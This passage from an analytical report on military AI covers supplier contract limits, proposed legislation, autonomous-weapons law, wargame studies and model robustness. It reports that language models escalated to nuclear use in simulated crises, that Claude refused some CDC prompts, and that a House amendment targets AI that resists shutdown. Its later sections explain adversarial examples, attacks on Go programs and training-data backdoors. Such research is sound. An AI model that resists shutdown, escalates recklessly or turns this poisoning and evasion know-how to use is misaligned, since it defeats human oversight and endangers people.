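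A supplier can forbid a use by contract or by training. Anthropic's two limits were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. If the department had broken them, the company might never have known. If it had found out, it could have sued or stopped supplying new versions, but the model already in place would have kept working. A supplier could still abuse such a clause by selling exceptions, or by requiring a phone call that a crew under missile attack would have no time to make. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Without such a clause, the government can abuse its freedom by secretly adopting a generous reading of the law. An auditor checking either side would need the contract, the legal opinions and the model's logs. An inspector general might obtain all of these, but the supplier would not.

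Training a model to refuse a use can prevent that use more effectively. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals could surprise a military staff at a bad moment, but they are fairly easy to audit. Testers can give the model several hundred lawful requests from real missions, count the refusals, and repeat the test with each new version.

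A contract can treat these powers separately. It could deny the supplier any remote access, allow updates only after government tests, and still exclude a few uses. Claude Gov's terms came close to this. The government would still object to such terms in principle, but it would no longer fear that the model might stop working in battle.

### Limits set by Congress

Under the "any lawful use" clause, the law is the only outside limit on how the military uses a model, so changing the law would change what every supplier's model may do. If Congress banned a use, no company would need to forbid it.

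The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026, would write much of the case for proof before fielding into law. It covers "high-consequence" uses, including autonomous weapons, some domestic analysis of individuals, and software that recommends lethal targets, a category that Directive 3000.09 generally leaves out. An official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, would have to approve each use in writing after seeing realistic tests, procedures for overriding the system, a fallback, and logs good enough for an investigation. The department would have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment of each category, or within 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances. The bill also defines tampering with safety filters or update mechanisms as an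 incident, which addresses the risk that most worried the appeals court.

In June, Representative Valerie Foushee offered the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill. It would ban funding for domestic AI surveillance that would violate the Privacy Act or that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, and for advanced AI systems that have shown they can resist shutdown. Before rejecting a system as a risk to human control, the department would have to notify the developer and let it respond, a process Anthropic did not get before its designation.

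Neither proposal appears to have become law, and neither would fully replace a supplier's knowledge. Foushee's ban would not cover surveillance that needs no warrant and complies with existing privacy rules, the gap Anthropic complained about. Statutes are also better suited to lasting principles than to the weaknesses of a particular model, which may change several times before Congress can amend the law. The government is right that elected legislators should set the permanent limits, but until they do, the clause leaves most of the decisions to the department that wants to use the model.

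### States that depend on foreign models

NSPM-11 protects only the American government. If a smaller ally uses the same American model, both the supplier and Washington may be able to interrupt its use. The memorandum calls for a strategy to share findings on foreign AI threats with allies but does not promise them a supply of models.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February shows how a dispute between an American company and its government could affect other countries. It barred every "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, it would have forced a European arms manufacturer that sells to the Pentagon to give up Claude even in work for its own government. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to impose this ban, but a manufacturer could not have relied on that in February.

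A smaller state can choose how much of this risk to accept. If it rents a model on the supplier's computers, it gets the newest version but has the least control over it. If it runs a copy on its own computers, as the Pentagon does, nobody can switch the copy off from abroad, but the state still depends on foreign updates and has less power than Washington to negotiate terms. It could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. No supplier can take that copy back, but a hidden flaw is just as hard to find, and the developer may be based in a rival country.

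Building a frontier model at home would remove most foreign control, but few states can afford it. Several states could share the cost, but they would have to agree on which of them may stop the model or forbid a use. A recognition model for drones is much smaller, so a state could build one itself and use foreign models for work it can do more slowly by hand, such as planning supplies. Wei and Shu's design, in which the state owns the software around the model, would make changing suppliers easier if another is willing to sell.

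## The case for keeping machine learning out of some tasks

Supporters of rapid fielding, prior testing, outside limits and government control all assume that a force may automate a task once the right safeguards are in place. Others believe that some tasks have no adequate safeguards and can be kept under control only by not automating them, either because no achievable test would give enough confidence or because a machine should not do the work however well it performs.

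People who want to keep machine learning out of some military tasks give different reasons, and each reason would rule out different systems. Some object to the errors of learned models, some to the commercial origin of the most capable ones, and some to any machine that selects a person to kill. The last objection also applies to landmines, which select their victims without machine learning. Lavender does use machine learning, but people carry out the killing.

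### Errors that nobody can rule out

The technical objection is that a learned model produces the most likely answer given its training examples, so its mistakes differ from human ones (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026, *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*). In the paper's example, a language model was told that a surgeon, "the boy's father", could not operate on his own son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that she was his mother, because its training text often included a well-known riddle with that solution. Few people would make this mistake, so a human checker might not look for it.

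Small error rates also add up. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection model that classifies 95% of images correctly. If an item needs 30 images, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. This assumes that errors are independent. In practice they tend to cluster, which makes the true figure lower. A model that misreads one snowy photograph, for example, will probably misread the next. Clustering is also dangerous because, unlike soldiers, who will make different mistakes, a thousand drones with the same model can all make the same mistake at once.

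Testers can put a bound on such errors for some tasks, although critics sometimes say that nobody can. If testers run n trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 clean trials would put it below about one in a thousand. This holds only if the trials resemble the real task. Testers can get close to that for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, but not for a model that decides whether a man in a crowded street is a fighter, because fighters and civilians keep changing how they behave. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a system that confidently flags a site because it resembles enemy positions from earlier conflicts, although civilians have since begun using such sites to move supplies.

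They want soldiers to understand how models fail and to train with one particular system until they know when to distrust it. They do not conclude that armed forces should avoid machine learning, and their argument supports keeping it out of a task only if nobody has the time or the information to catch an error before it kills someone.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, takes the stricter view that using a weapon whose output its user cannot "understand, predict or explain" amounts to blind firing, which is already illegal. Read literally, this would rule out most weapons that contain a large learned model, since nobody can fully explain one. But the ICRC's proposed treaty rule would prohibit only weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict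 and explain. That wording could allow a weapon whose model an officer can't explain, if the officer knows from tests what it will do when it meets a tank in a desert.

### Commercial models in targeting

A second objection applies to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies train on huge collections of mostly public data. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker opposed using these models for military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The training data include personal information about ordinary people, which could help an army, or its enemy, to profile them. An enemy may also be able to get the same model, study it for weaknesses, and plant misleading material on websites from which developers collect data. The paper concluded that military systems and personal data may need to be separated from commercial foundation models. In 2025 Khlaaf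 and Myers West added that AI companies were replacing established safety standards for defence systems with looser ones of their own.

Stadelmann and colleagues also warn that if both sides in a conflict rely on similar models, it is as if the same adviser were working for both.

These are reasons to reject one kind of model, but not to leave the task to people. A small recognition model that an army trains on its own images avoids most of these problems, although an enemy could still tamper with the images. Running a commercial model on a closed network doesn't remove anything the model learned in training. The Pentagon has chosen to use commercial models anyway, as its use of Claude against Iran shows. Following the advice of Khlaaf and her colleagues would mean not using the most capable models for targeting. There appears to be no public measurement of what a military would lose by doing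 this, or of how often security flaws in such models have caused harm in war.

### Who answers for a killing

The ICRC and the campaign for a treaty focus on weapons that attack people. In August 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

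Part of the case is legal. The laws of war place duties on people, including "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC reasons that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for enemy warships, which seldom stop being lawful targets, but much harder for people, whose status can change within seconds. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them for himself. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium regard it as a surrender while the United States and Canada regard it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk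 of breaking the law.

The other part of the case is ethical. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* identifies concerns about human agency, dignity and moral responsibility, and considers them most acute when a weapon targets people directly. On this view, a machine wrongs a man if it kills him because he matches a pattern, even if he is an enemy soldier, so greater accuracy would not remove the objection.

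Critics can point out that artillery crews also kill people they never see. A possible answer, based on the ICRC's legal reasoning, is that a gun crew chooses a specific place and time to strike, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not. The ICRC also insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and remains accountable for it, but responsibility is harder to assign if a munition kills a farmer in circumstances the commander could not have foreseen. A court would have to either acquit her, leaving nobody accountable for his death, or punish her for something she could not have predicted. Tight limits on the area, time and kind of target make strikes easier to foresee, so this argument about responsibility supports such limits at least as well as it supports a ban.

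The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. These rules would not cover targeting aids, so an army could keep a system like Lavender, which also reduces people to data, as long as an officer approves each name.

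### Missile defence, precision and verification

Navies and armies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades because crews could not react in time. Opponents of a ban cite this history, and the ICRC accepts it. The ICRC reports that forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians and with an operator who can intervene. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes its proposed limits as in line with that practice. Missile defence is therefore a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but not against the narrower ban the ICRC seeks. It is also weak evidence for machine learning, since the older guns follow written rules about an object's speed and direction.

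A stronger reply is that a learned model might tell a tank from a bus more reliably than a frightened soldier, so refusing to use it would lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", though those wars might have been worse without the technology. Even so, precision does not guarantee less harm overall. If a model halves the number of civilians killed in each strike and lets a force strike three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. To show that a model reduces civilian deaths, a military would have to publish both its strikes and the resulting deaths for comparable operations.

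A ban would also be very hard to verify. A drone that needs an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the requirement overnight. Inspectors therefore couldn't check compliance by counting weapons, as they can with missiles or chemical shells. A state that obeyed the ban might end up fighting one that had only pretended to.

The ICRC cites treaties against chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and a 1995 protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up than drones that can attack despite jamming. Still, much of the law of war works without advance inspection. Nobody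 can check beforehand that soldiers will spare their prisoners, but the rule against killing them affects how armies train and whom courts convict. Tamper-evident logs could help after a disputed strike if the attacking state agreed to show them.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported a 2023 General Assembly resolution on the urgency of the problem. Fewer have accepted the idea of a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at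 the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs such weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, but the account matches Jurist's on the outcome. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". During Friday night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still included negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone,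 leaving only a promise to "elaborate" an instrument.

The convention's expert group will draft that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold expects supporters of a treaty to pursue it elsewhere, as earlier campaigners did with landmines. They could then complete it without American or Russian consent, but the United States and Russia would probably not sign it.

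Planners who order weapons in the next two years will not know whether new international rules will apply to those weapons. One precaution is to buy weapons that also let an operator choose each target, so that a later ban would require changing settings and training rather than replacing the whole fleet.

### Nuclear command

Governments agree much more widely about nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have committed in some form to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

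The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still be used to assess whether a radar track is a missile, estimate what an enemy leader intends, or draft the options that a president sees. These earlier steps can matter as much as the final one. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer whose job was to assess warnings, not to decide on a launch, rightly dismissed a computer's report of American missiles. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy was broader, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The 2024 statement also did not define human control or provide a way to check it.

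A state may see an advantage in giving up some control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because people have less power to call them off.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used invented crises to test what language models would advise. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with five models that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Eight model-controlled nations chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, over 14 simulated days. Every model tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation* added two simple interventions to the same game and substantially reduced escalation. This suggests that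 the tendency depends partly on how people set a model up, so a bad result in one game does not justify excluding models from all strategic work.

Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate test with three newer models. They played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model held 14 of the 42 seats, because it also played one game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers of games:

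| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

The first column may slightly overstate actual use, since it would also count a model that jumped straight to threatening a strategic strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because random accidents built into the game escalated its smaller nuclear moves into full exchanges. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts, in 95% of the games, but that figure does not measure nuclear use.

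GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one, though Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other features of those scenarios. None of the three models chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked single questions instead of running long games. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and repeated each prompt five times, which produced 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers chose threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

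That is far below Payne's rates, but a rate per answer is not comparable with a rate per game. A 2% chance on each turn becomes about a 28% chance of at least one occurrence over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and scenarios, and from the way moves in a long game build on earlier ones.

Neither experiment can show how often a fielded system would recommend a nuclear strike. A real staff would give a model narrower work, such as summarising reports, and have its own views about the answer. A model may also treat an invented crisis as a game to win. Payne did not have people play the same games, so his results don't show whether officials would have been more restrained. The models tested are no longer the latest versions.

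The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found is more relevant to real use. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate for three models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on one fictional crisis, varying only the prompt's language. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, as Jensen and colleagues report. A general would soon stop trusting an adviser who kept changing his answer to the same question, but a staff that asks a model only once will not notice the inconsistency.

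### Tasks that advocates of speed also exclude

The United States and China, the two main competitors in military AI, have both publicly accepted that AI should not make the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the clearest exclusion they share. For other tasks, American officials have said what they do not intend to do but have resisted binding limits, including limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans in the dispute with Anthropic.

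Directive 3000.09 contains a partial exclusion, since its exemptions from senior review do not cover autonomous weapons that select people as targets. The Pentagon and the ICRC therefore both treat attacks on people as a special case, but the ICRC would prohibit weapons that Pentagon officials can approve.

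## Whether weaknesses in learned models can be repaired after fielding

Early fielding does little harm only if D in the earlier sum, the number of months it takes users to notice a flaw and engineers to correct it, stays small. Engineers can change a fielded model by training it on new examples, but how long the change helps depends on the cause of the error. Unlike snow, an enemy can adapt to a repaired model by studying it and looking for another way to deceive it. A saboteur may also have corrupted the training data in a way that nobody notices until a battle.

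### Changed conditions

Suppose a recognition model labels 95% of images correctly over grassland and 60% over snow. If one image in twenty shows snow, its overall accuracy is about 93%. If the war moves north and four images in five show snow, its accuracy falls to 67%, even though nobody has altered the model or tried to fool it.

To repair a model that fails to recognize tanks in snow, developers collect pictures of such tanks, label them and train the model further. This can be quick. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, by West, Keene and colleagues, describes how Ukrainian soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained a drone's recognition model within days in 2022, after new Russian camouflage caused recognition errors. The paper gives no detection rates before and after the repair. West, Keene and colleagues also worry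 that units which arrange their own patches will skip quality checks and end up with drones running different versions.

Air forces already update their libraries of enemy radar signals close to the front, which West and colleagues cite as a precedent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because adding an entry to a library does not change the others, whereas a model retrained on snowy scenes may get worse at finding tanks on grass.

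Before engineers can repair a weakness, someone also has to notice the failure. In one training exercise, US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. Its training images showed no one doing these things. West and colleagues argue that engineers could have retrained the system on the missed detections before the next engagement. But the Marines were on the engineers' side and could tell them what had happened. An enemy scout who evades the system will not tell them, so the weakness may last at least until the attack he is helping to prepare.

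### Deceptive inputs

An enemy can also search for changes that a person would hardly see but that greatly affect a model's answer. For example, a very simple model might multiply the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. A total above zero means "tank", and a photograph of a tank scores 0.6.

Now someone darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. No pixel changes visibly, but all the changes push the total in the same direction:

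10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer reports a tank. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.01. A model can therefore pass every test with ordinary camera noise and still fail against someone who knows its weights.

Training the model on the altered photograph is a weak repair. It changes the weights, so the old pattern of tiny changes may stop working, but another pattern, matched to the new weights, will still fool the model.

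Real networks are more complicated than this sum. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that networks behave roughly like the sum when the input changes only slightly, and other researchers have offered different explanations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) explains the weakness by geometry, using small colour images that each consist of 3,072 numbers. Natural photographs of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that a standard network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060. The images labelled "cat" therefore fill nearly the whole space of possible pictures, and a photograph of a lorry is never far from one of them. The network labelled about 95% of ordinary test images correctly, but none when an attacker could shift each number by up to 3% of its range.

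### Repairs to a superhuman Go program

The most thorough public attempts to repair such a weakness concern Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program in 2022, was far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it.

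Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that tricked the Go program KataGo into passing too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked mainly when KataGo played without looking ahead. They blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which found a different flaw. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Its training took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it played so badly otherwise that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the same trick and used it to beat several Go programs.

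*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. One was by KataGo's developer, who had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The original attacker no longer won any games against the repaired version, but after further training, using 8% of the computing that the repair had used, it won 92% of its games.

In the second repair, an attacker looked for flaws over nine rounds, and KataGo trained against each new attack. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had trained against. But one newly trained attacker beat it in 90% of games, and another, trained with less than 5% as much computing as KataGo, won 81%. Both used variations of the ring that a human player could handle as easily as the original.

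For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues built a program on a different kind of network, in case the flaw came from the design that most Go programs share. The ring attack beat that program too. The researchers now suspect the training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never face such strange moves.

The repairs helped somewhat. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that engineers can defend against any fixed attack, and the nine-round contest made later attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. Such a repair may last long enough to be useful if an enemy adapts slowly. But each new attack took far fewer resources than the defence it defeated.

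War differs from Go in ways that could help either side. The researchers could play against a copy of KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy who has never captured a drone must learn from a few encounters. But once he has a working copy, he can experiment in private, and he is not limited to legal moves.

### How robust models are in 2026

General-purpose models that interpret images are still easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered pictures so that a person would see nothing unusual but a model would describe something else. They developed the changes on public models, then tested them on six commercial models without access to their weights. Across hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%, depending on the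 model and task. The targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

The attacks used techniques that researchers had known for about a decade. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop them, because the model misreads the image and answers according to that misreading. An enemy could mislead a military analyst in the same way with an image posted on social media, where it controls every pixel. Attacking through a drone's camera is harder, because the enemy has to change the physical scene and cannot choose the light or the angle. In that case, cruder methods such as stickers may work as well as subtle ones.

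Training specifically for robustness helps. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that some resisted small changes much better than others, but even the best confidently recognised objects in vast numbers of images that would mean nothing to a person.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (2026)* reports a more encouraging result for a model that controls a robot. After retraining, the robot failed 14.4% of benchmark tasks under normal conditions and 17.0% under the strongest attack tested. The experimenters also tested versions that left out parts of the retraining. One failed 14.2% of tasks under normal conditions but 87.5% under attack, so a buyer who ran only ordinary tests could not have told it from the fully retrained version. Another resisted the attack fairly well but failed 31.6% of normal tasks, so a careless repair would have more than doubled the robot's everyday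 failures. These figures cover one benchmark and two kinds of attack, and the Go experiments are a reason to try new attacks on the repaired robot before trusting it.

### What DARPA has learned about military systems

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, has run two programmes on the problem. It began the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, after it observed that attacks were improving faster than defences. DARPA's *GARD* describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of their target. The programme produced a test bed, a software toolbox, training material for developers and a collection of deceptive patches. DARPA handed its defensive tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office in March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

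These tools let developers attack their own models before an enemy does. There appear to be no public figures on how much they improve a military system. A policy of fielding first and repairing later depends most on techniques for defending models after training. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, called those techniques "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

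The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to attack military systems in realistic conditions. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), most earlier demonstrations of such attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could examine the model. DARPA's *SABER* adds that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

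SABER is planned to last 24 months. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of planning, nine months of exercises against self-driving ground vehicles, a similar period with drones, and a final stage to write down the lessons. The defence firm BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the schedule started with that contract, the ground exercises will continue until about March 2027. No results appear to be public yet.

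There also appear to be no public figures from field trials of deceptive attacks on military imagery. The nearest evidence comes from simulation. *SAIPAS (2025)* reports that simulated objects placed near a target fooled a radar recognition model in 37.0% of cases, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. The attack might be easier or harder against a real radar on real terrain. The camouflage in Ukraine and the Marines' cardboard boxes at least show that some deception works outside the laboratory.

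### Adding sensors

If a painted pattern deceives a camera, a heat sensor may still detect the tank. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, and DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. SABER's ground vehicles carry cameras and laser rangefinders, and its drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras.

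How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two sensors' readings. If a drone attacks only when both sensors detect a tank, an enemy can protect his tank by fooling either one. If the drone attacks when either sensor detects a tank, the enemy can make it attack a bus by fooling just one. Designers have to choose which error to make harder to cause.

Vehicles can also check each other's reports. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths (2026)* tests a method that estimates how far to trust each source of shared sensor data. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.80 and 0.97 when attackers falsified one object, and at least 0.94 when they falsified three. The method is therefore least reliable against small falsifications, such as hiding a single missile launcher.

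Repairing a model does not secure everything around it. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, told SIGNAL Media that an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the data and the communication links. Even if engineers fixed a drone's recognition model perfectly, they could still lose the drone to a false position signal.

### Corrupted training data

An enemy who does not control a model's supplier may still be able to plant a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, through the training data, for instance by working for a firm that labels images. The behaviour appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a mark in a picture, so testers who don't know the trigger will probably miss it.

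Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to teach a model of any size they tested to produce gibberish after a trigger, while a hundred were too few. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the corrupted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers had previously assumed that larger models would need more corrupted documents because they learn from more text.

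The experiment removes a reason for thinking that size alone protects a model. It does not establish that 250 documents could make a planning model give subtly bad advice, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and frontier models are much larger than the models tested.

In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training the model on clean text. This slowly weakened the hidden behaviour, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. They did not test whether such behaviours survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. A force would also have trouble knowing when a repair was complete, because it cannot check for a trigger it has not found.

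Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a hidden behaviour. They told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When the researchers trained a copy of the original model on only those lists, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of the others.

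Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast between examples with and without the name is responsible. When every example contains the name, nothing in the training data ties the unusual behaviour to the name rather than to the task of writing numbers. Examples without the name separate the two. The same thing happened with an image classifier trained on 500 handwritten digits with a white patch and a false label. It gave the false label to 9.8% of new digits with the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without a patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

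The models in these experiments were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the corrupted ones. The effect still undermines an obvious safety check, training a test model on a suspicious batch to see whether it misbehaves. The batch could pass this test and still cause misbehaviour in a model trained on the full collection. The result is compatible with that of Souly and colleagues, who added the clean text after planting the behaviour, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and corrupted examples. A force that pools images from many units for its monthly retraining is also mixing data, so it cannot assume that the clean images will counteract the corrupted ones.

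### One flaw in a thousand drones

A flaw that survives repair does more damage when every unit has it. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, each with a 5% chance of failing in battle. If the failures are independent, for instance because motors wear out at different times, the army loses 50 drones on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the army will almost never lose as many as 100.

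Suppose instead that all the drones use the same recognition model, and there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a pattern that defeats it. The average loss is still 50 drones, but the army loses either none of them or all of them, and the standard deviation is about 218. A procurement report that gave only the average would make the two fleets look equally safe.

Splitting the fleet among several models changes the risk, as long as their flaws are independent:

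| Fleet | Standard deviation | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model | 218 | 5% | 5% |
| Two models, 500 drones each | 154 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Four models, 250 drones each | 109 | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Every drone fails independently | 7 | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Adding a second model makes losing all the drones much less likely but losing half of them more likely. If the army can fight on with 500 drones, the second model is worth adding. If its plan needs 600, two models are worse than one, and four are better than one or two.

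Independence is hard to achieve, however. The ring attack worked on ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Golaxy and other Go programs as well as KataGo, although different teams had built them. Zhang and colleagues fooled several companies' models with images they had prepared using public models. If a pattern that defeats the first model has a 60% chance of also defeating the second, the chance of losing both halves of the fleet is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, which is twelve times the figure in the table.

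### Buying one model for a whole force

With a single model, the army pays for only one set of tests, engineers repair one product, and soldiers learn one pattern of mistakes. When there are too few evaluators, one well-tested model may be safer than four poorly tested ones. A single model is usually enough for drafting letters, where staff can correct an error the next day.

The case for variety is much stronger for drones and targeting aids, because an enemy chooses where to direct its effort. If one pattern can disable every drone in a force, the enemy can justify funding a large laboratory to find it. The 5% in the calculation may therefore rise as the fleet grows.

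Buying from two companies does not guarantee variety if both trained similar networks on the same public images. A planner could ask for different training data and sensors, then measure how much the models' weaknesses overlap by trying every attack that succeeds on one model against the other. That measurement would replace the guess of 60%.

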